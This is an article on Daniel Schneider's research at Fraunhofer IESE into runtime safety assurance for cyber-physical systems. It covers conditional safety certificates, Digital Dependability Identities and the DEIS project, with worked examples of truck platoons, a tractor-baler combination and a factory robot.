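# Daniel Schneider on conditional safety certificates and dynamic risk management for autonomous systems

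## Daniel Schneider's career and his case for checking safety at runtime

Daniel Schneider is a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. He works on cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled systems that sense and act on the physical world, such as cars, tractors and factory robots. His central claim is that engineers cannot finish showing such a system to be safe before release if it will connect to partner systems they have never seen or if it relies on machine learning, so part of that work has to wait until runtime, when the system is operating. He and his colleagues have built several mechanisms for this, including conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), Digital Dependability Identities and a framework called dynamic risk management.

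Schneider took his doctorate at the University of Kaiserslautern in 2014 with the thesis *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems*. The idea is older than the thesis. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Daniel Schneider 0001*, lists a 2009 paper with Mario Trapp on runtime safety models and a 2010 paper on conditional safety certificates. *Verlässlichkeit von Systemen*, a 2024 interview in Fraunhofer IESE's magazine, lists him as Division Manager for Dependable Systems, and the institute's author page for him still gave that post in July 2026. Jan Reich, a frequent co-author, has led the institute's Safety Engineering department since 2024, according to his profile there. Schneider shares his name with at least eleven other researchers, including one at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also in Kaiserslautern. The newest item on his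 dblp list, last updated in August 2024, is a January 2024 overview of dynamic risk management that lays out his reasoning most fully.

### How engineers assure safety before release

Conventional safety engineering does nearly all of its work during development. Trapp and Schneider (2014), in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, describe the process using the terms of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. It begins with a hazard and risk analysis, in which engineers list what could cause harm and rate each case by its severity, by how often the situation arises (exposure) and by how well the people involved could still avert the harm (controllability). They rate "hazardous events", each of which combines a hazard with a particular situation and operating mode. Unrequested braking, for example, is a hazard that produces a much worse hazardous event on a motorway with a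 lorry close behind than in a car park.

Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, which states what the system must or must not do and carries an integrity level that sets how rigorously engineers must meet it. The engineers then refine the goals alongside the design and search for causes of failure, for instance with fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They choose measures to avoid those faults, remove them through testing, or tolerate them in operation. Finally, the safety manager writes an assurance case (also called a safety case) as the basis for certification. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

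The resulting certificate usually covers only one configuration. Trapp and Schneider note that in avionics, verification and certification take 60 to 70 percent of development costs, and recertifying a small change can cost as much as the original certification or more. Many standards also prohibit techniques such as dynamic reconfiguration.

Standards use integrity levels partly because engineers cannot measure the very low failure rates that safety targets require. In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains where the usual aviation target comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about $10^7$ flight hours. If ten systems each have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of the hundred is to occur in the life of the fleet, each may have a probability of about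 $1/(10^7 \times 100) = 10^{-9}$ per hour. But engineers cannot accurately measure or predict software failure rates much below $10^{-3}$. Standards therefore require more evidence at higher levels, without making clear how much confidence the extra evidence adds. Rushby cites an analysis of avionics code that found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between the most critical level and the next one down, though he adds that suppliers may simply use the same process for both. The evidence for the established method, which is the baseline for judging any runtime method, is therefore weaker than its paperwork suggests.

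### Three trends that undermine the method

Established methods also assume that engineers know the system and its surroundings completely. Schneider writes in the talk abstract *Safety in Open Systems* that this can no longer be taken for granted. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to automation, interconnection and machine learning, each of which undermines a different part of the assumption.

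Automation moves perception and judgement from a human operator to the machine. A conventional hazard analysis can count on a driver to notice trouble and react. Under the standard classification of driving automation, drivers may take their eyes off the road from level 3 upwards, though at level 3 they must still take over when the system asks. Schneider and colleagues point to doubts about whether this works in practice, because a driver may need longer to resume control than today's perception systems can look ahead. Above level 3, the driver is no longer part of the safety concept, so the system has to recognise which situation it is in and how dangerous it is. Real surroundings are too varied to list in full beforehand.

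When interconnected products come from different manufacturers, neither manufacturer knows the safety properties of the other's product. Combining safe parts also does not necessarily produce a safe whole. This is a harder problem than unreliable communication, which engineers know how to account for in a sound safety concept. In Rushby's example, a jet engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, or it could blow them off. Nobody could discover that rule by studying the messages between the two controllers, because the danger lies in the physical machinery they share.

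Engineers use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify. They train a neural network to detect pedestrians, for example, because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. They therefore have no complete set of requirements to verify the network against. They also lack adequate means of analysing what it has learned. Various techniques give indications of how well a network performs, but according to Schneider and colleagues, none yields hard evidence that it will do as intended in any situation.

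### The argument for moving assurance into operation

Schneider's case starts from the premise that some unknowns cannot be resolved during development. Trapp and Schneider grant that engineers could in principle analyse every adaptation of a closed system, whose parts and variants the manufacturer knows, although the number of states can become unmanageable. The premise is solid for open systems, because no manufacturer can enumerate products that other companies have not yet designed. A manufacturer could keep the old method by refusing all partners except those it has tested, but it would give up the system's openness.

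The next premise is that many of these unknowns can be resolved once the system is running. A newly connected tractor can transmit its own safety properties, and a camera can detect fog. The premise is persuasive for facts of this kind, provided that manufacturers agree on formats and protocols for the exchange and the transmitted information is correct. Schneider and colleagues call the lack of such formats and protocols a significant obstacle. Rushby had already worried about faulty components that publish wrong descriptions of themselves, and he suggested either trusting only components certified to degrade cleanly or combining several sources. If each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value, an algorithm can derive a correct interval from $2f+1$ sensors even when $f$ of them are faulty, so three sensors can tolerate one faulty sensor.

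The premise is weaker for machine learning. A monitor can measure how far an input departs from the training data, and a large distance is a good reason to doubt the output. But the monitor cannot supply the missing specification or determine whether a particular classification is right.

Schneider objects to covering everything engineers do not know by assuming the worst, because the resulting systems are too slow or too restricted to be worth much. His group's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated driving that includes a safe lateral distance between cars. Engineers fix its parameters during development, regardless of the traffic the car later meets, so the car may drive overcautiously. Human drivers break the same rules quite often. Schneider's alternative, which he gives in the Fraunhofer IESE interview, is a system that can assess the actual situation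 and therefore needs to do only what safety requires.

This is mainly a claim about usefulness. Schneider and colleagues suggest that excessive caution might even reduce safety, but they don't quantify the added danger or the lost performance. The loss surely varies a great deal between applications, and the argument is no reason to abandon worst-case design where the loss is small.

Schneider's group concludes from these premises that part of the assurance process should move to runtime. The system would need to assess the current risk, including the risk of what it is about to do, and its own safety-related capabilities at that moment. They compare this to how people handle risk when they operate dangerous machines by hand.

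If the software that estimates the risk is a learned or statistical model that nobody can fully assure, one unassured model is monitoring another, and the combination is no better assured than the original. Schneider and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They propose taking safety responsibility away from the machine learning component and giving it to separate, redundant channels. Several layers may monitor the component, and some of these may use AI, but the last should be simple and built by traditional methods so that engineers can assure it in the usual way. Ideally, the outer layers work well enough that the last one rarely has to act.

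That answers the objection as stated, but a simple channel still has to notice the danger, and the same paper says that judging a system's surroundings often requires AI-based perception. Trapp and Schneider had earlier described "safety bags", monitors that detect and handle failures in operation, as still very limited in practice. The answer is also in tension with the complaint about worst-case design. If the last layer keeps its fixed, cautious settings, it limits what the more sophisticated layers above it can gain. But if a runtime estimate loosens those settings, as Schneider and colleagues propose for RSS, safety depends on that estimate.

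They have a good solution for one half of the problem, checking a system's own capabilities. These checks can consist of simple yes-or-no conditions, which engineers can develop to a high integrity level with familiar methods. They call it an open research question whether equally effective safety measures exist for AI-based estimates of the danger outside.

### Rushby's just-in-time certification

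Rushby had proposed moving certification into operation two years before Schneider and Trapp's 2009 paper, and both the 2014 survey and the 2024 overview credit him. He started with configuration data, which can run to 50,000 lines for an aircraft's shared computing platform. An error in the data can disable many functions at once, and testing is very difficult because a given system may configure itself only once. A program could, however, check the single configuration that is about to be loaded. Rushby generalised this to any part of a certification case that consists of automated calculation rather than human judgement, which could in principle run later. For example, engineers could generate a monitor that blocks every violation of a protocol, instead of proving beforehand that a component will follow it.

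He also argued that runtime analysis might be *more* credible than design-time analysis, because engineers at design time must anticipate every future state of the system, while runtime analysis needs to cover only the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only for a short time ahead. He acknowledged that the most ambitious version, in which the system works out its own safe strategy, requires a formidable amount of computation. In a follow-up, *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) pointed out that developers increasingly settle a system's final configuration after the design stage, whereas certifiers traditionally expect to examine a finished product.

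Schneider and colleagues describe Rushby's approach as still focused on single systems. This is a little ungenerous, since his 2007 paper already has components publish models of their behaviour and their requirements for safe operation, so that others can check them. Trapp and Schneider more fairly call the work conceptual, since it offers directions but no engineering method that a manufacturer could follow.

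### How much safety work can move

Trapp and Schneider's survey covers open adaptive systems, which can connect to partners unknown at development time and change their behaviour as conditions change. They build on "models at runtime", which a system keeps and consults while it operates. They move the products of the conventional safety process into operation one at a time, starting with the final certificate and working back to the initial hazard analysis. Each stage in the table requires the ones above it.

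| Stage | What the system does for itself | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCertificates@Runtime | Checks the conditions attached to certificates that experts approved earlier, and combines the certificates of connected systems | Can join new partners in ways that engineers anticipated | Engineers must foresee all variants |
| SafetyCases@Runtime | Re-evaluates the argument behind a certificate, switches to another line of argument, or repeats predefined checks | Copes with too many configurations to list, and with some unforeseen design changes | No expert approves the final certificate; arguments now written in prose need a formal notation |
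| V&V-Models@Runtime (validation and verification) | Devises new tests and pass criteria, and may locate and remove faults | Produces evidence for changes that no predefined test covers | Automates work that developers already find hard |
| HRA@Runtime (hazard analysis and risk assessment) | Identifies new hazards, reassesses old ones and revises the safety goals | Allows even the requirements to change | May invalidate the whole existing argument for a goal |

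Methods further down the table are more flexible, but authorities are less likely to accept them. The authors expect certificates to be accepted most readily and call acceptance of a full runtime hazard analysis quite improbable. They say this is a qualitative estimate, made without practical experience, which assumes that acceptance falls as the system takes on more responsibility and complexity. They recommend a mixture in which every module presents a certificate to its partners, and only modules that have to adapt freely use the more flexible methods internally. Those modules should be kept small. Certificates whose conditions all hold still do not guarantee a safe combination, so some further checks on the whole may be necessary.

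They favour runtime certificates, the stage for which they had their own method, ConSerts. It was the only approach they listed for that stage, and they found none for the last two stages. Their reasoning does not depend on this, because an assessor who approves predefined variants has to take less on trust than one who approves a machine that writes its own safety argument.

Runtime safety cases have since become a research field of their own. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and colleagues with the idea of dynamic safety cases, and uses monitoring data to revise confidence in individual claims. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes Open-DSC, a proof-of-concept tool that combines design-stage safety models with evaluation during operation. Fraunhofer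 now lists Trapp as director of another institute, Fraunhofer IKS, whose *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* advertises safety cases with runtime evidence as a service to industry.

More surprisingly, Schneider has returned to hazard and risk analysis, the stage considered least acceptable in the survey. He and his colleagues describe dynamic risk assessment, one half of dynamic risk management, as a partially dynamic form of this analysis. Their layered design makes this approach easier to justify to an assessor, as long as the last layer is responsible for safety.

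Standards partly address safety checks at runtime. Daniel Schneider and colleagues cite a German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842, for supervisors that monitor a system's normal function. In January 2024, however, they still found safety standards insufficient for cooperating automated systems. At the time, the EU was extending its machinery rules to autonomous mobile machines, and the harmonised standards for its AI Act were still in preparation. As of April 2026, ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, had only recently entered revision, according to Moritz Schneider of BMW in Fraunhofer IKS's *Interview with Moritz Schneider*.

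## Conditional safety certificates: how they are written, combined and evaluated

A conditional safety certificate (ConSert) is a machine-readable statement of the safety guarantees that a system gives if certain conditions hold. Unlike an ordinary certificate, it covers several configurations, and the system determines during operation which of them applies. Schneider's group sketched the idea for cars that communicate with each other in *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010). In *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (2013), Schneider and Trapp then worked out how to specify the certificates and convert them into models that a machine can evaluate.

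### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

A guarantee is a safety property that a system offers to its partner systems. A demand is a property that the system needs from a partner before it can give the guarantee. Runtime evidence is a yes-or-no condition that the system checks during operation.

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks. A human drives the first truck, and the second follows automatically at a short distance to save fuel. The follower's best guarantee is that the trucks keep a safe gap at close spacing. This guarantee depends on the demand that the leader's reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. It also requires runtime evidence that the communication delay is below 300 milliseconds and that the follower's measurement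 of its own speed is working properly.

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*, give the formal version. A ConSert is a set of Boolean functions, one for each guarantee level of each service the system offers. Each function is a graph without loops, written as a tuple $(D, R, BG, E, g)$. $D$ stands for the demands, $R$ for the runtime evidence, $BG$ for the logic gates, $E$ for the directed edges that connect everything, and $g$ for the output, which is true when the guarantee holds. For the follower's best guarantee this gives

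$$g_1 = d_1 \wedge r_1 \wedge r_2$$

with one demand, two pieces of evidence, a single AND gate and four edges (three into the gate and one out of it).

The next guarantee down has the same form but allows a speed error of 4 km/h. The leader can give the 2 km/h guarantee only while two separate measurements work, one from the wheels and one from the engine speed. If the wheel measurement fails, the leader can still give the 4 km/h guarantee, so the follower drops to its second level and the platoon continues with a wider gap.

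The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, $v^2/2a$. Suppose the leader reports 80 km/h and can brake at up to 9.81 m/s², the limit Reich and colleagues assume. If it is actually travelling 2 km/h slower, the calculated gap is about 1.2 metres too short. If it is travelling 4 km/h slower, the follower has to add about 2.5 metres to the calculated gap.

ConSerts use only AND and OR gates. Because there is no NOT gate, losing a piece of evidence can remove a guarantee but can never create one. The monitoring code that Fraunhofer IESE generates from ConSerts also treats an unknown reading as a "no", so missing data leads to a weaker guarantee.

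### Deriving a ConSert from an assurance case

Schneider and Trapp's group wants safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue ConSerts before release, after a strict manual check of the safety argument, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The manufacturer has to prove that every guarantee follows from its conditions, which makes the ConSert part of the assurance case.

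Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an online handbook on ConSerts from 2022, gives a procedure for deriving a ConSert from an assurance case. The argument in an assurance case branches from a safety goal at the top down to the evidence. The goal becomes a guarantee. If a branch ends in a condition such as "if another system provides this service", the engineers turn that condition into a demand. Conditions that nobody can settle before operation become runtime evidence. Some of this evidence requires a person, such as a health and safety engineer who confirms that the installation is correct. An argument that needs all its branches becomes an AND gate, and one that needs at least one branch becomes an OR gate.

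Before that, the engineers have to decide which quantities to measure. For each variable in the gap formula, Reich and colleagues could either assume the worst value or monitor the real one. They assumed the worst value for the leader's braking and monitored the leader's speed. They then divided the safety measures between the trucks, giving the follower overall responsibility because only it can bring the platoon to a safe state if the radio link fails. They also advise limiting the number of demands between systems, since manufacturers have to define an interface for each one.

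### The round baler

The group's standard example is tractor implement management (TIM), which lets an implement, such as a baler, control the tractor that pulls it. According to Schneider and colleagues, the TIM products on sale in 2015 worked only for particular pairs of machines whose manufacturers had analysed the combination in advance.

The example is written from the viewpoint of a company that builds a round baler and doesn't know whose tractor the baler will control. The baler drives the tractor along the swath, the row of cut crop, and can use a scanner at the front of the tractor to adjust speed and steering. When the bale reaches a set size, the tractor stops, the baler ejects the bale and the operator restarts the process.

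In the example, manufacturers have agreed that the supplier of the baling application is responsible for the whole combination. The supplier's engineers therefore analyse hazards that may originate in another manufacturer's tractor, such as the tractor accelerating by itself from standstill. Under ISO 25119, the safety standard for agricultural machinery, the authors rate this hazard as life-threatening and uncontrollable. Near housing, they assume that bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10 percent of operating time, which requires agricultural performance level (AgPL) d, one of the standard's integrity levels. Elsewhere they assume 0.1 to 1 percent, which requires only the less strict level c.

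This difference leads to three guarantee levels. The paper doesn't list the conditions for each level, so the last column of the table gives a simplified version.

| Guarantee | Permitted operation | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high integrity | Full automation | Tractor and scanner guarantee level d |
| 2, medium integrity | Full automation in certain areas only | Tractor and scanner guarantee level c; satellite position and map show that no housing is near |
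| 3, default | Restricted operation, for example without automatic steering or acceleration from standstill | None |

In the notation for ConSerts, the first guarantee begins like this:

```
TIMBalingSwSc(1): AgPL = b,
SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d
```

The top line names the type of service and its rank, with 1 as the best, and sets level b for all its safety properties. The next line sets the stricter level d for one property, self-acceleration at standstill. A further entry does the same for late acceleration at standstill, with a parameter of 30 seconds. The names and parameters must come from an industry-wide standard or guideline.

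The evaluation starts after the operator has coupled the machines, mounted the scanner and selected the baling application on the terminal in the cab. The tractor and the scanner are the leaves of the hierarchy because they need no services from other systems. Each checks its own runtime evidence and passes its guarantees upwards. The baling application, which is the root, compares these guarantees with its demands, adds its own evidence and determines the best level it can offer. If the tractor can currently guarantee only level c, the first level fails. The application then checks the position and permits full automation if the field is far enough from housing. Otherwise it restricts operation to the default.

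The second level depends on the map and satellite position being reliable. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism must itself be safe, but they assume that it is. This is a large assumption, because Reich and colleagues require a runtime monitor to have the same integrity level as the hazard it guards against. The location check would then need level d, which would in effect shift effort from the tractor manufacturer's acceleration control to the baler manufacturer's navigation.

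### Matching systems and repeating the check

Systems have to evaluate ConSerts when they connect and again during operation. The first evaluation, a composition check, establishes whether the systems could ever cooperate safely, and the second establishes whether they can do so at that moment.

In the composition check that Fraunhofer IESE describes, a guarantee satisfies a demand only if both refer to the same type of service and their values are compatible. The values may be binary, categories such as good, medium and bad, or numerical ranges with units. For numerical ranges, engineers must specify which range has to contain the other. If $G$ is the guaranteed range and $D$ the demanded one, a limit on an error requires $G \subseteq D$, so a leader that guarantees a speed error of 0 to 2 km/h meets a demand for 0 to 4 km/h. A minimum, such as a robot's need for an area to stay clear for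 at least half a second, requires $D \subseteq G$.

Reversing the subset relation would be dangerous, and the handbook's sample file seems to do so. It contains a demand for a transmission delay of at most 5 milliseconds but specifies $D \subseteq G$. Under the stated rule, a link that guarantees at most 10 milliseconds would pass and one that guarantees at most 3 would fail. The file is only a teaching example, but a manual check of a ConSert has to catch this sort of error.

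The composition tool adds systems to a graph one at a time, starting with those that have no demands. It rejects a system if nothing already in the graph can satisfy one of its demands, so the user has to find an order that works. Taken literally, this rule is too strict for the baler, because a tractor that can never reach level d would fail the check even though the baler could still work safely at its second or third level.

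While running, each system has a monitor that collects evidence, receives its partners' guarantees and sends out its own. The monitor takes a majority vote over recent readings so that a single faulty value doesn't interrupt the work, but this delays its response to real failures. With three readings at ten per second, a real loss of evidence takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to register. A truck at 80 km/h covers 2 to 4 metres in that time, so engineers need to include the delay when they calculate the safe gap.

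### Emergency braking and a factory robot

In *Safety-critical systems with Machine Learning component*, a talk to Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, Schneider (2022) applied the same scheme to a car's emergency brake. The certificate guarantees that the car will stop within 10 metres if the road's friction coefficient is above 0.9 and the maximum brake force exceeds 15,000 newtons. If the friction coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.9, it guarantees a stop within 20 metres. Below 0.7, or in heavy rain, it gives no guarantee.

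The slide gives no speed and indicates that it omits some conditions, so the figures are best read as an illustration. They are plausible for town traffic. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car can stop within 10 metres from about 48 km/h, and a 1,700-kilogram car needs a braking force of roughly 15,000 newtons to do so.

Fraunhofer IESE's handbook gives a more complete example, in which a robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology picks material out of boxes while a person supplies and removes them. The systems exchange the shortest time in which a person could reach the robot. A laser scanner guarantees a certain time, the workspace subtracts network delays, and the robot arm can move only at a speed that lets it stop in the time left.

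The scanner's guarantee follows from the size of the zone it watches. The calculation assumes that people approach at 1,600 millimetres per second. If $S_{LS}$ is the distance that the scanner's own response time and measurement errors use up, a zone of size $S$ guarantees

$$t = \frac{S - S_{LS}}{1600\ \text{mm/s}}$$

An extra 800 millimetres therefore gives the robot another half second. Requiring the scanner to confirm each detection more times makes false alarms less likely but uses up some of this time. With a scan cycle of 30 milliseconds, going from 2 evaluations to 16 adds 0.42 seconds to the response time, so the zone has to be 672 millimetres larger to give the same guarantee.

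This example shows the appeal of ConSerts better than the baler does. The factory can switch to a different scanner model without changing the robot's safety argument, as long as the new scanner guarantees enough time.

### Tools, the benchmark and practical trials

Engineers can draw ConSerts in Fraunhofer IESE's modelling tool safeTbox. A second tool, conserts-rs, checks whether several ConSerts fit together and generates monitors in Rust. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) introduced the generator in *Live in ConSerts* and tested its feasibility on a robot-assisted manufacturing task.

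The generated code has about 150 fixed lines plus roughly 10 for each element of the ConSert. A ConSert with 50 elements would need about 650 lines, which a reviewer can read in full. In 2022 the developers could not yet validate the next step, compiling this code into an executable program.

Fraunhofer IESE's handbook chapter *Evaluation Time* describes a benchmark on a small processor running at 64 MHz with 256 kilobytes of memory. Manufacturers do not use this board for safety functions, but its speed and memory are comparable to those of boards they do use. The test set all evidence to false and combined it through an OR gate, which is the worst case because the processor has to examine every input. The institute published graphs of running time and program size without stating the figures. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because one processor cycle takes about 16 nanoseconds, so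 even at 100 cycles per input a monitor with 100 inputs would finish in about 0.16 milliseconds.

In his 2022 talk, Schneider listed cars, farming, manufacturing and medicine as fields in which research and industry projects had evaluated ConSerts since 2013. The published cases differ a good deal in how far they went:

- **Cars and trucks:** The platoon comes from an industrial case study, but the paper only derives the certificates and reports no driving tests. The emergency brake is an illustration on a slide.
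- **Farming:** *Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013) reports a feasibility study within an industry project. The baler is a worked example on paper.
- **Factories:** The robot is a real demonstrator, though the handbook warns that its risk assessment may be incomplete or incorrect.
- **Drones:** The EU project SESAME used ConSerts to combine several safety monitors on a group of drones and tested them in search-and-rescue scenarios.

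None of these is a product on the market. *ConSerts*, Fraunhofer IESE's page advertising the method to companies, offers tools, software libraries and protocols but names no customer. The page also suggests using ConSerts during development, to certify products with many variants step by step. Industry may adopt this use more easily, since it doesn't require an authority to accept a decision that a machine makes in the field.

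The developers and their project partners carried out these trials themselves. Schneider's thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems*, concluded from its own validation that the approach was feasible but had limitations. The trials support the claim that engineers can write and run ConSerts, but they provide no accident or failure data and no comparison with a conventional design.

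### Limits of the method

A ConSert describes only one system, so it can't by itself ensure that a combination of safe systems is safe. To address this, Schneider and colleagues' 2024 overview requires one system to organise each cooperation. That system, like the baler, becomes the root of a temporary hierarchy and takes responsibility for the whole. Its manufacturer analyses the hazards of the combined application in advance and turns the results into demands on the partner systems.

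This works well when one machine is clearly in charge, but less well on a road, where the authors expect platoons and overtaking manoeuvres to form several such hierarchies at once. A truck may belong to two of them, and each root checks only its own hierarchy. If the two manoeuvres interfere, neither manufacturer has necessarily analysed the result.

ConSerts also cover only the variants that engineers foresaw. Schneider and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for a simple method that fits established safety engineering, and they point out that several variants still allow better performance than assuming a single worst case. If the system recognises that no variant fits, it falls back to a restricted mode, which reduces performance but not safety. Changes that no condition refers to are the dangerous ones. For example, if someone builds a playground beside a field and the map is out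 of date, every condition for the baler's second level is still met.

Boolean logic can't express how certain a piece of evidence is. Suppose a guarantee requires a "yes" from all of ten independent checks, each of which wrongly reports "yes" 1 percent of the time when its condition has failed. If all ten conditions fail together, a false guarantee is almost impossible. If only one fails, the chance is 1 percent, because the other nine checks give no protection. A false guarantee evaluates to "true" in both cases. Engineers can deal with this by building each check to a high integrity level, which is feasible for a wheel sensor but much harder for a camera that has to recognise people. In 2015 the group named uncertainty as a topic for further work. In 2020 it planned to add probabilistic reasoning, and in 2024 it still described calculation with probabilities as something researchers could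 investigate.

The remaining obstacle is getting manufacturers to agree. A baler can use a tractor's guarantee only if both manufacturers use the same service types, safety properties and units. They also need a common protocol for the evaluation and shared definitions for any runtime evidence that involves more than one machine. In farming, industry guidelines already define how implements and tractors exchange commands, but Schneider and colleagues note that these guidelines don't tell a baler manufacturer anything about the safety of the tractor's functions. Fraunhofer IESE proposes that standards organisations define the missing vocabulary, perhaps as an extension of an existing international data dictionary, IEC 61360. Competing manufacturers would have to agree on this vocabulary before any of them could sell a machine that benefits from it.

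## Digital Dependability Identities and the DEIS project

A ConSert contains only the outcome of a safety argument, namely which guarantees hold under which conditions. The argument and the analyses behind it stay in the manufacturer's tools. In 2015 Schneider and Trapp, together with Yiannis Papadopoulos of the University of Hull and engineers from Siemens and the Austrian company AVL List, proposed a Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) that would contain the argument and analyses as well. A DDI is a machine-readable model of how dependable a component or system is, and the manufacturer keeps it up to date while the product is in use. Dependability includes properties such as safety, reliability and security.

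Much of the problem arises long before runtime. A vehicle manufacturer has to build one assurance case from the results of suppliers that use different safety tools. Schneider and colleagues considered it unrealistic to make every company in a supply chain adopt the same method. The manufacturer also has to repeat this work often, since it may assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year. If the finished products connect to each other in the field, they have to combine their safety information again, perhaps with no engineer present.

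### What a DDI contains

A DDI takes the form of an assurance case. It contains the safety requirements for a component, the argument that the component meets them, and the evidence, such as fault trees. It also models how a fault in one part spreads to others and lists what the component needs from its surroundings.

Companies can exchange DDIs only if they share a format, which the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel is meant to provide. It defines which elements a DDI may contain and how they may refer to each other, so each company can keep its own tools and convert the results. The ODE builds on the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains that SACM can link a claim directly to the fault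 tree that supports it, while the established graphical notations describe evidence in prose, so software can't detect when the evidence has changed.

Engineers also need tools that build and merge DDIs during development. Schneider and colleagues planned converters for existing fault-tree software and an algorithm that distributes integrity levels among the parts of a system. The algorithm's result is valid only if the parts that the model treats as independent are independent in the actual system.

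They proposed a central registry for use in the field, where a manufacturer could check whether a new product would work safely with products already on the market. Systems that meet without this check would carry their DDIs on board and evaluate them automatically.

### From a supplier's fault tree to a runtime monitor

Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017) describe in *DEIS* how DDIs would pass along a supply chain. The speed measurement in the truck platoon can illustrate this, with invented failure rates.

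The truck manufacturer tells a supplier that its wheel-speed sensor must not report a speed more than 2 km/h too high. The supplier draws a fault tree in its usual tool, calculates that such an error occurs with a probability of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and exports the result as a DDI. The supplier can leave out its circuit details and describe only the failures that the truck manufacturer would notice.

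The manufacturer then connects this DDI to its own analysis. The truck also calculates its speed from the engine, with the same error rate, and compares the two values. A dangerous error goes unnoticed only if both values are wrong at the same time. If they fail independently, the probability of this is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$ per hour.

Suppose the manufacturer later moves both calculations to a single processor, which has a probability of $10^{-6}$ per hour of corrupting both values at once. The overall probability rises to about $10^{-6}$, a hundred times the old figure, although the sensor hasn't changed. Because the DDI links each claim to its evidence, a tool can mark the claim of independence and every claim that depends on it for review, while the supplier's analysis remains valid. The tool can do this only if the model includes the processor.

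Before release, the engineers reduce the DDI to what the truck needs during operation. Reich and colleagues keep the guarantees, the demands, the conditions to monitor and the software that evaluates them, and leave out the fault trees. The monitor in the truck uses this reduced version.

Wei and colleagues at the University of York would keep more of the assurance case on board. Sensor data would update the models that serve as evidence, and an algorithm would periodically re-evaluate the argument. They consider certificates insufficient because a guarantee doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Certificates, which Trapp and Schneider prefer, are more practical for machines from competing manufacturers. Without them, a baler would have to evaluate a tractor's safety argument on its own, and the tractor's manufacturer would have to disclose that argument.

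### How ConSerts relate to DDIs

In 2015 Schneider and colleagues called ConSerts an "embryonic" implementation of the DDI, because ConSerts covered only safety and were not yet mature enough. By 2020 Reich and colleagues were using ConSerts as the main part of a runtime DDI. Fraunhofer IESE's 2022 handbook lists ConSerts and fault trees among the techniques that a DDI can hold. Its workflow exports a finished ConSert as a DDI in the ODE format, but according to a note in the handbook, ConSerts "have not been completely integrated into the DDI framework". The institute was continuing the integration in the EU project SESAME. A manufacturer can therefore use ConSerts without adopting DDIs, and the trials of ConSerts provide little evidence about whether the larger format works.

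### The DEIS project

The European Union funded the development of DDIs through DEIS (Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems), under grant 732242 of its Horizon 2020 research programme. The project's coordinator was based in Graz, and its last reporting period ended in December 2019. Armengaud and colleagues came from ten organisations:

- **Companies:** AVL List, Siemens, General Motors' propulsion division in Turin, Ideas & Motion and Portable Medical Technology
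- **Research institutions:** Fraunhofer IESE, the universities of Hull and York, Politecnico di Milano and Dundalk Institute of Technology

They chose four use cases.

| Use case | System | Intended role of DDIs |
|---|---|---|
| Driver health | Measures the vital signs of people in a car and can activate automated driving in an emergency | Protect health data and confirm who sends and receives them |
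| Driving simulator | Tests automated functions, such as one that adapts a car's speed to the traffic lights ahead | Save energy while keeping the car safe, including against cyberattacks |
| Railways | Trackside and on-board units of the European Train Control System, often from different companies | Exchange safety requirements, models and assessments during development |
| Cancer care | ONCOassist, an app that supports oncologists' decisions | Check that the app and hospital records can exchange data reliably |

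The railway case is closest to the supply-chain problem of 2015. In a 2019 paper on it, Reich, Schneider and Marc Zeller of Siemens used DDIs to check safety requirements automatically against fault trees and records of the evidence. The health and cancer cases mostly concern data security and integrity, so they test how broadly the format applies more than whether it makes machines safer.

*Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS*, published in the EU's research database CORDIS, describes the project's results. The partners released the DDI technology free of charge, published 35 peer-reviewed papers and wrote one-page success stories about 20 "tangible outcomes". They reached all their milestones but delivered some documents late. On its project page, CORDIS had also announced a significant reduction in development time and cost of ownership. The results summary gives no figure for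 either reduction, and papers and milestones don't measure them.

### Deriving monitors for a truck platoon

Reich and colleagues' 2020 paper is the most detailed account of how engineers get from a hazard to a runtime monitor. They began with the full formula for the safe gap, taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

$$d = v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_F\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a_F\,\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}$$

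Here $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and $\rho$ is the follower's reaction time. During that time the follower might accelerate at up to $a_F$. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least $b_F$, while the leader brakes at no more than $b_L$.

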